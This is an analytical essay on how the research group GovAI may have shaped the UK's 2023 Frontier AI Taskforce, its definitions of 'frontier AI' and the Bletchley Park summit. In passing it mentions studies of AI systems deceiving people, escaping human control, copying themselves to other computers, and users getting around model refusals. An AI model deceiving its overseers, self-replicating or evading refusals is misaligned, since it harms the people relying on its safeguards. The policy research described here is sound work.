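One GovAI research scholar, Ben Clifford, fits the description. According to his GovAI profile, he worked with the British government on the summit and the AI Safety Institute, and was project manager of an international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio chaired. He shares the surname, but GovAI does not call his government work a secondment, and neither document identifies him as the relative. Before GovAI he had founded a start-up, run sales teams and worked in product management. If he was the person GovAI lent, that background suits its phrase "implementation capacity" much better than a career in research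 would.

GovAI's other staff profiles do not identify a second secondee. The 2024 annual report lists everyone who worked at GovAI that May. Anderljung's entry includes his 2022 loan to the Cabinet Office but nothing at DSIT. Lennart Heim advised the British government, according to his entry, which doesn't include when or on what terms. The list would miss anyone who had already left, and it includes only nine of the 13 research scholars GovAI had hosted since the start of 2023. If GovAI's plural is accurate and refers to different people, at least one secondee remains unidentified.

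It is also uncertain whether any of them worked in the Taskforce. DSIT also housed a separate summit team and officials working on AI regulation, and someone on loan to the department could have joined any of the three. The two secondees the Taskforce named, Siddarth and Huang, came from the Collective Intelligence Project, not GovAI, which makes it slightly more likely that the GovAI people worked elsewhere in DSIT. This is weak evidence, since Hogarth's reports named only a handful of the people who worked for him.

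Clifford helped to prepare the summit as the prime minister's representative from 1 August to 2 November 2023, and he sat on the board that advised the Taskforce and then the institute. A GovAI scholar related to him worked in the same department, possibly in the same months. If the dates overlap, GovAI had a personal connection to someone central to the programme. The register contains no evidence that Clifford arranged the posting or that it broke a rule. The rules required him to declare interests of close relatives that might appear to conflict with his public duties, and he declared this one.

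The secondment agreements would probably answer most of these questions, since such agreements normally state who is going where, for how long and who pays. Neither GovAI nor DSIT has published one.

### Partner organisations and looser ties

The Taskforce had named 11 partner organisations by the end of October 2023. GovAI was not one of them, and the partners' work helps to explain why. ARC Evals, Redwood Research and RAND worked on assessing risks from the most capable models. Trail of Bits worked on cybersecurity, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models might deceive people, worked on the risk of losing control of AI. The others were Advai, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, the Center for AI Safety, OpenMined and the Collective Intelligence Project.

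The Taskforce did not require its partners to do technical work, though. It wanted the Center for AI Safety partly to help it deal with other scientists, and the Collective Intelligence Project develops new ways of governing technology. A policy group could have made the list, so GovAI's absence is somewhat significant. The institute had more than 20 partners by February 2024, when Hogarth named three of the new ones, and GovAI was not among them either.

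Two of the 11 partners had people with GovAI connections. Siddarth, a co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, had co-written "Frontier AI Regulation". But the paper was not mainly about the social tests she worked on for the Taskforce, and GovAI does not list her as an affiliate.

Andrew Trask, who leads OpenMined and also works at DeepMind, is on GovAI's current list of affiliates, though the list does not show whether he was one in 2023. That year he wrote a paper with Garfinkel and two others on how privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people learn something from data or a model without seeing all of it, could help with AI governance. The Taskforce engaged OpenMined on a related problem, building infrastructure to help governments and AI research organisations do safety research. Its announcement did not mention Trask. This kind of controlled access was OpenMined's own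 business, so he had no need to get the idea from GovAI.

Bengio had read at least one paper that GovAI wrote or helped to write. GovAI says that expert testimony to the US Senate cited "Frontier AI Regulation", and it links to Bengio's testimony from July 2023. He joined the Taskforce's board within weeks. He was already among the most cited AI researchers alive, however, and had plenty of other reasons to favour regulation.

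The field is small, so other connections like this are easy to find. Tasha McCauley, a GovAI adviser, held an adjunct post at RAND in 2024, and Heim had moved from GovAI to RAND by May of that year.

### The criticism of the Taskforce's network

Several journalists reported on the connections themselves. In September 2023, Politico covered how people whom Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* called "Silicon Valley doomers" had influenced Sunak's AI plans. Its report included concerns about the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the parent of ARC Evals. Shortly before the summit, Byline Times published the findings of The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit that works on democracy and disinformation. The Citizens claimed that the Taskforce was "riddled with conflicts of interest" and included several followers of effective altruism. It argued that technology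 companies and effective altruists had together pushed the government to focus on distant catastrophes rather than harms that AI was already causing, such as bias and disinformation.

The investigation concentrated on four people:

- Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021. In 2017 he was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a home with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, when it gave OpenAI $30 million. Karnofsky later advised ARC, which Christiano co-founded and which became a Taskforce partner.
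- Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, had raised £130 million the year before from investors who included Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman.
- Krueger had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism.
- Bengio's institute in Montreal, Mila, had received about $10 million from Google since 2016.

Christiano's case is the most serious because the Taskforce appointed him to its board and announced a partnership with ARC Evals, part of his organisation, in the same progress report. The Taskforce had a fair reason to choose ARC Evals, since very few groups had tested models before release. But with so few testers, a government needs clear rules about who advises on choosing them, and the Taskforce did not say whether Christiano had stayed out of the decision. It is also unclear whether ARC received public money.

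Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" the $2.3 million. The Citizens listed the grants without saying that, and research grants of this kind normally pay for a laboratory's students, staff and computing. The money was not personal income, though it could still make a researcher reluctant to disagree with his funders. The complaint about Bengio rests on money that Google gave to a large university research centre, and by 2023 he was publicly urging governments to regulate companies like Google.

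Neither The Citizens nor Byline Times mentions GovAI, although it fits their description better than some of their targets do. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave Krueger most of his grants, were also among GovAI's main funders, and a charity from the effective altruism movement handled GovAI's money. The investigators probably did not mention GovAI because they worked from the names the Taskforce had published, which did not include it. They also could not have known about Clifford's relative, because DSIT did not publish Clifford's register until a year later. Their work supports the claim that effective altruist money had reached people around the Taskforce, but it is not evidence that GovAI had influence there.

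It is harder to accept the critics' inference that the Taskforce concentrated on extreme risks because of who was in it. Sunak announced a safety summit on 7 June, five days before Hogarth's appointment began and three months before the Taskforce named its advisers. It is at least as likely that the government first decided to examine dangerous models and then looked for people who studied them. Effective altruist funders had paid for much of that research when few others would, so many of the available experts had taken their money.

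That answer rebuts the charge that individuals schemed, but it supports part of the critics' case. A funder that supports a neglected field for ten years helps decide what the field's experts worry about, and the government inherits those priorities when it hires them. The Citizens asked why ministers had not chosen researchers with a different outlook. The Taskforce had made some effort to include them. It brought in Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on ethics in machine learning at Twitter, along with Siddarth and Huang, and societal harm was one of the four subjects of its summit demonstrations. But Hogarth announced in February 2024 that Chowdhury would not continue as a research director, partly so that she could focus on other projects. The institute appointed Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who had worked with DeepMind, to lead its research on AI's effects on society.

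*Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), published by the online magazine spiked after the summit, argued more harshly that "weirdos have captured Westminster" with money from billionaires such as Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also paid for most of GovAI's grants. "Captured" is too strong, because people who had captured the government would presumably have got more from it. Three of the seven advisers on the Taskforce's board came from the national security establishment, the government kept its plans for AI in public services, and it passed no law to restrict AI companies.

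DSIT did not respond to the questions from The Citizens. The UK government had said in June that Hogarth would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, and the Taskforce's first report said that all appointments would follow the department's normal conflict-of-interest rules. The department did not explain how it applied those rules to the advisers, which was the investigators' main question.

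Clifford answered one of the charges, that talk of frontier risks would help large companies shut out smaller ones. In *What does the future of AI look like?*, he replied that start-ups had "no more vocal champion" than him and that the summit was about models which only a few companies were building. Hogarth's defence was that the government needed its own experts. He told TIME, in *Ian Hogarth*, that the Taskforce was the most significant effort by any country to tackle AI safety. It aimed to do research inside government that only companies could do at the time. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of corporate influence, but it does not address how he chose his advisers.

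The registers that DSIT published in October 2024 show that it took Hogarth's conflicts of interest seriously. He sold his shares in the AI companies Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera at their June 2023 value, so that he could not profit from any rise in their value after he became chair. He also gave up any gain from his stake in Stability AI. He sold his shares in Faculty too, although the department had ruled them outside the Taskforce's scope. Faculty later became one of the 11 partners.

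Clifford also owned shares in Faculty, which he did not finish selling until early 2025. His register does not show when he bought them or whether he had any part in the partnership. *Revealed*, a 2025 article in the investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale, reported that he had financial interests in almost 500 technology companies and that his register had left out several AI businesses. The reported omissions are a reason not to treat the registers as complete, including on links with organisations like GovAI. Clifford has since taken a job at Anthropic and, because of it, resigned as chair of ARIA, a government research funding agency. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* credited him with building much of the Taskforce and the summit, and noted that nobody had accused him of doing anything improper.

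## GovAI research in the government's 2023 documents

The Taskforce's records barely mention GovAI, but some of GovAI's wording appears in government publications from autumn 2023. When the Taskforce took its new name on 7 September, the government defined "frontier AI" as highly capable foundation models whose dangerous capabilities might be "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". GovAI had used the same definition in a blog post on 10 July, with 20 consecutive words identical. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the history of the term, quotes both versions.

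A match that long is very unlikely to be a coincidence. GovAI's post introduced the "Frontier AI Regulation" paper but worded the definition slightly differently, and the government followed the post's wording. Markus Anderljung, Jonas Schuett and Robert Trager, who all worked at GovAI, wrote the post. So whoever drafted the announcement was using GovAI's own text, or something copied from it. But 18 days later the government replaced this definition with one that looks more like the AI companies' work.

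### The argument of "Frontier AI Regulation"

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses why the most capable models might need their own rules. It defines frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could severely endanger public safety. Its examples are models that could help a non-expert make new biological or chemical weapons, spread disinformation tailored to each reader, carry out catastrophic cyber attacks, or escape human control through deception.

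The word "could" was deliberate, because many of the precautions they proposed have to be taken before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They thought no model then in use had such abilities, but that regulators should assume the next generation might. As a first way to identify these models, they suggested looking for any trained with an exceptional amount of computing power, perhaps 10^26 calculations. They left out narrow systems, such as a model that only designs toxic molecules, because more targeted laws could deal with those. They acknowledged that their definition was too imprecise to put into law.

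They described three problems that make these models hard to regulate:

- Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, during training or long afterwards, when users find better prompts or connect the model to other software. Nobody can test for everything.
- Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. The same request may also be harmless from one person and harmful from another.
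- Models spread quickly. Training the best ones cost tens of millions of dollars, but running a finished copy is far cheaper. In February 2023 Meta let selected researchers download its LLaMA model, and within about a week users had posted it on several websites.

They concluded that governments should oversee these models from development onwards, because rules for particular uses, such as policing or power stations, would do little about a criminal who had downloaded a dangerous model. This challenged British policy, since the March 2023 white paper left regulation to the existing bodies that oversee each use.

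Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to help set safety standards, to require developers to register and report on their work, and to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. They thought companies were unlikely to regulate themselves well enough. Under their initial standards, developers would assess a model's risks by testing its dangerous capabilities and how well people could control it, let outside experts examine it, follow set rules on how to release it given its level of risk, and repeat the assessment when new information came in.

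The government accepted much of this diagnosis. In its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, published on 25 September, it warned that even a model's builders sometimes cannot predict its capabilities, and that the models could by default reach people "who might wish us harm". But it did not adopt the remedy in 2023, creating no licences or duty to register and relying on companies to cooperate.

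### Two definitions in three weeks

The summit introduction also contained the government's second definition of frontier AI, which depends only on how a model compares with the best models of the time. It keeps "highly capable" from the first definition but refers to "general-purpose" models, which are roughly what GovAI meant by foundation models. Anderljung and colleagues had avoided the term "general-purpose AI" to prevent confusion with a category in the European Union's AI Act.

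The government dropped the requirement that a frontier AI model be potentially dangerous, so it could apply the term to the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Anderljung and colleagues had doubted that any model then in use was dangerous enough to qualify. The government instead used danger to help set the scope of the summit, which included some narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. The GovAI paper had left these systems to other laws.

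| Date in 2023 | Who used the definition | Which models count | Must they be potentially dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Anderljung and colleagues | Highly capable foundation models | Yes |
| 10 July | GovAI, in its blog post | Highly capable foundation models | Yes |
| 26 July | Frontier Model Forum | Models better than the best existing ones | No |
| 7 September | UK government, renaming the Taskforce | Highly capable foundation models | Yes |
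| 25 September | UK government, introducing the summit | General-purpose models as good as the best existing ones, or better | No |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up that July, defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The government's definition is similar but uses "match or exceed", which includes models already on the market. The shared wording is shorter than the 20 words from GovAI's post and the idea is simpler, so this is weaker evidence of copying. The government said it had built on definitions from "civil society and corporate actors", who could be GovAI and the Forum.

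GovAI may also have had some influence on the second definition. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested that regulators could identify potentially dangerous models by focusing on those that advance the state of the art, and officials may have turned this rule of thumb into the definition.

The government did not explain the switch. The first definition would have been awkward at a summit meant to build a shared understanding of the risks, because delegates would have had to agree that a model might be dangerous before calling it frontier AI. A company could also have denied that its model qualified. The new wording was not entirely clear either. In *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), officials wrote that future systems would need better memory, planning and accuracy to "fully meet the definition", although the best existing models meet it automatically.

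### The dispute over the word "frontier"

In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, an academic who works on responsible AI and was taking part in the summit, wrote that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". He said that the government had let the industry set the agenda and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former FHI administrator, replied that the first proper definition he could find was in "Frontier AI Regulation", a paper written mostly by people who did not work at OpenAI, though he understood that the term had been used earlier.

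According to Making Science Public, a Chinese minister spoke of "frontier AI-related science issues" in March 2018, and Chinese researchers used the term "frontier AI" in journal articles from 2019. They meant only that the work was new and advanced. Anderljung and colleagues added the idea of danger.

Stilgoe still had a point about the industry. Four of the 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, as many as listed GovAI, and a fifth author had worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. Two more were from Google DeepMind and one was from Microsoft.

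Helfrich (2024) argued in *The harms of terminology* that the term "frontier AI" does harm and that people should reject it. A post on Making Science Public connects the word "frontier" with American myths about the conquest of the Wild West and with the idea of a pioneer, which is flattering to a company that sells a "frontier" model. The post also raises the worry that talk of frontier AI distracts people from systems already in use, such as inaccurate and racially biased software in policing and the courts.

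Part of this complaint is about studying advanced AI, not about the word. The essay *Anticipatory AI Ethics* answers a similar objection, that studying the effects of future systems feeds hype and hides present harms. It argues that such work is defensible if it is modest and keeps to futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now. Someone could accept this argument and still want a different name for the models.

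According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, terms and definitions can affect policy agendas and how well laws work. The review gives the summit's use of "frontier AI models" as an example.

According to *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the EA Forum, "frontier AI" is very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, which is what much work on AI governance is about. The post also warns against focusing on those models alone. The term works best as a label for this changing group of models. The government's second definition is closer to this use than GovAI's, because it lets people call a model frontier AI without implying that it is dangerous. But it does not resolve critics' objection that the summit should have been about something else.

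### A survey of what AI companies should do

The other main GovAI paper that may have influenced the government's documents is *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, published in May 2023. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do to reduce risk. All seven authors worked at GovAI, so this study is much more clearly GovAI's work than "Frontier AI Regulation" is.

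Between 26 April and 8 May they invited 92 people to take the survey and received 51 responses, a response rate of 55.4%. Respondents rated 50 statements, each about something the companies should do, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For the average statement, 85.2% of respondents agreed at least somewhat. Agreement reached 98% for several practices:

- assessing risks before releasing a model
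- testing for dangerous capabilities
- paying outsiders to audit models
- restricting how people can use a model
- red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses.

Every statement had majority support except the one that companies should notify each other before releasing powerful models. The statement that companies should avoid releasing models much more capable than any existing model drew the most disagreement, at 16.2%.

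The consensus came from a small circle. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they knew. About half of the respondents worked at AI companies, and these respondents agreed with the statements more than academics and people from non-profits did. Of the 33 respondents who let GovAI publish their names, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, including GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe. Two worked at Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder, and one was Trager, from GovAI.

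The statements also rarely specified how or when a company should do something. Schuett and colleagues thought this had probably raised agreement, but called it "a feature, not a bug", because others could work out the details later. They suggested that the British government could use the results when drafting its AI regulations.

The survey's statements came partly from what companies already did or planned to do. For example, OpenAI had hired the Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals, to test GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour before its release, and had said that it would commission outside audits. A government document may therefore resemble the survey because both describe the same company practices.

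### The government's nine processes

The document most like the survey is the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which came out on 27 October, five days before the summit. It describes nine kinds of safety process that frontier AI companies could adopt. The government had also asked leading companies to set out their own policies in the same nine areas. According to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, six did so: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. So the choice of processes affected what companies disclosed, even though the government said it was not mandating any of them.

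| Government's process | Closest statements in GovAI's survey | Other likely sources |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Assess risks before training and release; pause if a model proves dangerous | Anthropic; ARC Evals |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | Test for dangerous capabilities; commission audits and red teams | Companies' pledges; ARC Evals |
| Reporting and sharing information | Report incidents; publish risk assessments; notify governments | Companies' pledges |
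| Security, including of model weights | Protect against espionage; track every copy of a model | Companies' pledges |
| Reporting of vulnerabilities | Pay people who report flaws | Companies' pledges; OpenAI |
| Identifying AI-generated material | None | Companies' pledges |
| Research on AI risks | Assign a significant share of staff to safety | Companies' pledges |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Restrict and monitor use; check customers' identities | OpenAI; Google DeepMind |
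| Controls and audits of training data | None | "Frontier AI Regulation", in part |

Seven of the nine processes have some counterpart in the survey, but the government traced six of the nine to pledges that leading companies had made in July 2023. GovAI published its survey two months before those pledges and may have had some effect on them, though the companies had been doing some of these things before GovAI wrote the survey.

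The other three processes are a better test, because the government did not take them from the pledges. Under responsible capability scaling, a company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, commits to extra precautions at each level of risk, and prepares to pause if it does not have them in place. None of the survey's 50 statements includes fixed thresholds with commitments attached. "Frontier AI Regulation" comes closer, since its standards tie a model's release to its assessed risk. But Anthropic had published a "responsible scaling policy" in September 2023, and ARC Evals was promoting policies of the same kind, so those two organisations are more likely sources for both the idea and the name.

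To address misuse, the government recommended monitoring how people use a model and checking the identity of some customers. Most survey respondents had supported both practices, but OpenAI already listed customer checks among its best practices, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind already monitored use of their systems. The survey had nothing on training data.

Some of the wording in the government's advice on testing is closer to GovAI's. The government recommended testing models for dangerous capabilities and "lack of controllability", which Anderljung and colleagues had also paired. The government explained in a footnote that others call controllability "alignment" or "steerability", so it had chosen one term among several. It also described dangerous capabilities as abilities that could cause harm through "intentional misuse or accident", a phrase Anderljung and colleagues had used for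 the harms they had in mind. These similarities suggest the drafters had read the paper, but they are much shorter than the match in the September announcement, and either phrase could have come from elsewhere.

The government gave more detail than GovAI on some points, especially what outside testers need. It recommended giving them enough time, versions of a model without its safeguards, and the ability to train the model further, while keeping the model on the company's servers if the testers could not protect it from theft. Schuett and colleagues had only asked whether companies should commission outside audits before releasing powerful models. These details look like the work of people who had tried to test a model, which fits the Taskforce and ARC Evals better than GovAI.

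### Citations and acknowledgements

The government cited "Frontier AI Regulation" in the fifth of the seven footnotes to *Emerging processes*, to support the minor point that some training data may increase a model's dangerous capabilities. None of the footnotes cites the survey.

The acknowledgements are better evidence, because they independently support GovAI's claim that it advised British policymakers in 2023 and connect that advice to a particular document. The government thanked GovAI, eight other organisations and four Oxford academics for contributions that included commenting on drafts, discussing research questions and suggesting practices. It did not specify what each organisation contributed, so GovAI may have suggested several practices or only commented on a draft. The other organisations included the Alignment Research Center, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RAND and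 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which has a much broader interest in AI's effects on society. Before the document came out, the government also showed it to the companies that were publishing policies.

GovAI is less visible in the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced models that officials prepared for the summit. Its 279 references include neither "Frontier AI Regulation" nor the survey. Nobody from GovAI was on the panel of eight experts who commented on the paper, though one member, Sara Hooker of the research lab Cohere For AI, had co-written "Frontier AI Regulation". Officials would probably have cited at least one of GovAI's two papers if they had been central to the government's thinking about risk.

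The government's 2023 documents did cite other work by people with GovAI connections. They cited Shevlane on structured access, and Dafoe and FHI's "Racing to the Precipice" on how competition can discourage strict safety standards. They also cited Anton Korinek, an economist who listed GovAI among his affiliations in "Frontier AI Regulation", on the concentration of market power. Four references are to ARC Evals' work on whether AI systems could carry out long tasks by themselves, including copying themselves to other computers.

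Officials also cited "Model evaluation for extreme risks", published in May 2023. Shevlane led the work at Google DeepMind after leaving GovAI. His co-authors included Ben Garfinkel and Anderljung of GovAI, Jade Leung, then at OpenAI, and Dafoe, by then at DeepMind. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Yoshua Bengio, who both later advised the Taskforce, were also co-authors. If officials took the idea of testing for dangerous capabilities from this paper, it is hard to divide the credit between GovAI and the other organisations involved.

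Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is another example. She was one of the six main contributors to "Frontier AI Regulation", co-wrote the paper on model evaluation and took part in GovAI's survey. The government also thanked her organisation for its help with *Emerging processes*. The organisation had published *Future Proof* in 2021, so officials could easily have heard these ideas first from Whittlestone, who had worked some of them out with people at GovAI.

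## GovAI and the planning of the Bletchley Park summit

Rishi Sunak chose two men from outside DSIT to prepare the summit, neither of whom has a known history at GovAI. GovAI offered them ideas in public and in private, and one of its research scholars worked with the government on the event. Much of what GovAI had suggested then happened, though other groups had made many of the same suggestions.

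### The planners and their timetable

Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black became the prime minister's representatives for the summit in August 2023. Clifford was a technology investor who also advised the Taskforce. According to UKTN's *DSIT appoints Entrepreneur First chief to lead AI safety summit* (2023), Black had been deputy national security adviser and Britain's G7 and G20 "sherpa", the official who negotiates for a leader before a summit. He was at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, on leave from the civil service. Robert Trager, who leads GovAI's work on international governance, also became a fellow there, though perhaps only after the summit.

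Clifford knew the companies, Black knew how governments negotiate, and DSIT's officials did much of the remaining work. Emran Mian, a director general at the department, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the officials who set up the summit had also worked on the G7's talks about AI. They therefore had some experience of AI diplomacy before GovAI offered any advice.

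At the same hearing, a week after the summit, Clifford explained why Sunak had wanted to hold it so soon. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of $60 million. Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much, and nobody could predict what those models could do.

The plans were vague at first. In June the UK government said that the summit would consider "the risks of AI, including frontier systems" and how countries could reduce them together. It named the place and the dates on 24 August, in UK government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*. On 4 September the UK government published five objectives:

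- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need to act
- a process for continuing to work together internationally
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
- subjects for joint research, including how to evaluate what models can do
- a demonstration of how safe AI could do good around the world.

The government said these built on "initial stakeholder consultation and evidence-gathering" but did not name the people or groups it had consulted, which may have included GovAI. Formal talks with other countries and AI companies began the same week, leaving the planners about two months before the summit.

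On 16 October the UK government released the programme. The first day would have eight roundtables. Four would cover risks: misuse, sudden jumps in what models can do, loss of control, and effects on society such as bias and election disruption. The other four would be about what companies, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. On the second day, Sunak would meet a small group of governments, companies and experts while Donelan met ministers from the other countries.

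### GovAI's workshop and its list of goals

Soon after Sunak announced the summit, GovAI held a small expert workshop on what the summit might achieve. In July, before the planners had started their jobs, Garfinkel and Heim described ideas from the workshop in a blog post, *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* They wrote that the post was not a consensus statement, and GovAI added that its blog posts represent their authors' views, not the organisation's.

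GovAI organised the workshop without the government, so the event alone does not link GovAI to the summit's planners. GovAI held it under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not identify speakers or other attendees. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether anyone there also advised officials.

Most of the suggestions fell into six groups. Countries could sign a joint statement, which Garfinkel and Heim thought should at least acknowledge that extreme safety risks are a global priority. They could take the first steps towards new international institutions, which might do research, build expert consensus, set standards or test models. Britain could show other countries its own policies, including a system for evaluating models, guidance for companies and plans for licences.

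Companies could make promises that commercial pressure would otherwise discourage, such as spending a minimum share of their resources on safety or pausing development if a model did badly in certain tests. The summit could raise awareness, partly by demonstrating the risks. Participants could also agree to meet every year and set up expert working groups in the meantime.

Garfinkel and Heim wrote most about China. Several people at the workshop thought the summit might be the only chance to include it in productive talks, because the G7 and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, would leave it out and the United Nations might move too slowly. They also thought the chance might not last. China was still forming its policy on advanced AI, and it would be more willing to accept international rules that it had helped to write. US controls on chip exports would probably only delay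 its ability to build dangerous models.

One participant disagreed, arguing that inviting China might put off other countries, cause more arguments and make people less frank. Garfinkel and Heim replied that smaller side meetings could reduce these problems, though not remove them. They ended by advising the government to weigh the benefits against the difficulties and to consult other likely attendees. The only participant they named was Fynn Heide, a GovAI research scholar who studied Chinese AI policy and believed that the summit could influence China for the better.

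### How the list compares with the results

The table compares the ideas in the July post with the government's objectives and the summit's results. Most of the results come from a ministerial statement of 9 November, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

| Idea in the July post | Closest government objective | What happened | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joint statement that extreme risks are a global priority | Shared understanding of the risks | 28 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which covers catastrophic risks along with many others | Partly matched |
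| First steps towards international institutions | Continuing international process | Britain and the United States announced national institutes that would work together | Partly matched |
| Building expert consensus | Shared understanding of the risks | Countries backed a "State of the Science" report, with Yoshua Bengio as chair | Partly matched |
| Showing off British policy on testing and company practice | Measures for organisations | Britain launched the AI Safety Institute and published its guide to safety processes | Matched |
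| Promises from companies | Measures for organisations | Seven companies published safety policies; nine agreed to let governments test new models | Partly matched |
| A minimum share of company resources for safety | None | The companies made no joint promise of this kind | Not matched |
| Plans for licences | None | Britain announced no licences | Not matched |
| Demonstrations and wider awareness | Shared understanding of the risks | The Taskforce opened the roundtables with demonstrations | Matched |
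| Yearly summits | Continuing international process | South Korea agreed to a summit within six months and France to one after a year | Matched |
| Inviting China | None | China attended and signed the declaration, but did not join the talks on testing | Matched |
| None | Using AI for good | Britain and its partners announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa, among other funds | Not matched |

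Heim made a similar comparison after the summit. He concluded that the outcomes in the post had been achieved, except that it was too early to judge how far British policy would spread. His standard was looser than the one used in the table, where a result is a full match only if it did what the post described. For instance, Garfinkel and Heim had wanted countries to call extreme risks a global priority, but according to UK Parliament, participants at Bletchley held "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised".

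GovAI could have influenced the government's objectives, since it published its list about two months before they came out, but most of the matches are on points that almost any adviser would have raised. International summits usually produce a joint statement and often a promise to meet again. The government had already said in June that it wanted countries to develop a shared approach and agree on ways to evaluate the most significant risks. The Taskforce was building a team to test models, and three companies had promised it access, before GovAI suggested that Britain show this work to other countries.

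The planners also had their own explanations for several results. Clifford told MPs that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had inspired the scientific report, and that the president of the European Commission had called for something similar. Participants in meetings before the summit had asked for a clearer picture of the evidence, and the UK government concluded that a synthesis of the world's evidence would be useful and that Britain would be well placed to lead it. GovAI's suggestion about expert consensus fits this history but isn't needed to explain it.

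Clifford said the same about the timing of the next summit. The planners chose six months instead of a year because the technology was moving quickly and they worried that international bodies would take too long. Garfinkel and Heim had suggested yearly meetings.

The decision to invite China is the one GovAI most likely influenced. In mid-August, UKTN (2023) reported that the summit would bring together "like-minded" nations, a phrase diplomats would not normally use for a group that included China and Britain. If the government had not yet decided to invite China, it was still open to persuasion a month after GovAI made its case. The second day also followed GovAI's advice about side meetings. China joined the ministers' discussion of the scientific report, while Sunak held separate talks on testing with allied countries and nine companies.

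Clifford gave another account of these arrangements, in which the planners decided early on to make the first day broad and always meant to keep a session on the second day for like-minded countries, because testing would involve national security. He added that Chinese AI companies served customers only in China, where Western companies had none. A former sherpa like Black would not have needed GovAI to suggest a private meeting among allies. Clifford's reason for including China was that it was the second-biggest power in AI by most measures, an argument many people could have made. He didn't mention that China's openness might be temporary, which was the most distinctive part of GovAI's case.

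### Memos, staff and a place at the summit

GovAI's private memos might lead to a different conclusion. GovAI mentions them in the same passage as the summit and the AI Safety Institute, but does not say how many concerned the summit, when it sent them or to whom. They could have affected the objectives if they reached Clifford and Black in August, but at most the details if GovAI sent them in October.

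The work of Ben Clifford, the GovAI research scholar, is firmer evidence of involvement. He worked with the government on the summit and was project manager of Bengio's scientific report, which involved thirty countries. Matt Clifford told MPs that a panel of scientists would supply the expertise and a small secretariat, whose members would not be academic experts in AI, would type up the report. Managing such a project is demanding, but the scientists decide what the report says.

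Ben Clifford's GovAI profile does not describe his tasks before the summit. He might have organised sessions, drafted papers or helped to choose guests, roles with very different amounts of influence. Still, his work connects GovAI to the summit and then to one of the summit's main results, which none of GovAI's publications can do.

GovAI was also invited to the summit. The UK government listed it among 46 academic and civil society organisations, including the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Alignment Research Center, the Future of Life Institute and GovAI's largest funder, Open Philanthropy. Invitations were selective, since attendance was limited to about 100 participants, but they also went to organisations that disagreed with GovAI on most issues.

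The list does not include individuals' names, and GovAI says only that it "offered remarks at the summit itself", not who spoke for it or in which session. The chairs of the eight roundtables were ministers, a government scientist and people from research institutes and policy groups, and none came from GovAI. The chairs' conclusions, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), do not attribute points to anyone. GovAI's remarks may have been a prepared speech or a few comments in a closed room.

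GovAI also brought recent research to one of the summit's hardest questions, whether developers should publish their models for anyone to download. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues had argued that, although publishing software had done much good in the past, the risks of publishing some models likely to appear soon might outweigh the benefits. According to GovAI, the work drew attention from policymakers in Britain, the United States and the European Union.

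Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances, reported a similar concern. He noted that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its developer has published it, though published models also help research and transparency. Matt Clifford told MPs that open publication was one of three questions on which big differences remained. GovAI's work may have informed the discussion, but the summit did not settle the question.

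### What other groups advised

Other organisations were advising the same planners, and comparing their requests with GovAI's helps to show how much weight to give the matches. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) wanted the summit to move from voluntary promises towards enforcement. In *Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit*, CLTR asked companies for detailed commitments that outsiders could check, and asked governments to make companies report on their AI development. It thought reporting rules were the best first step because governments could begin on them at once while working out the rest of the law. It also wanted Britain to present clear plans for regulating AI at home.

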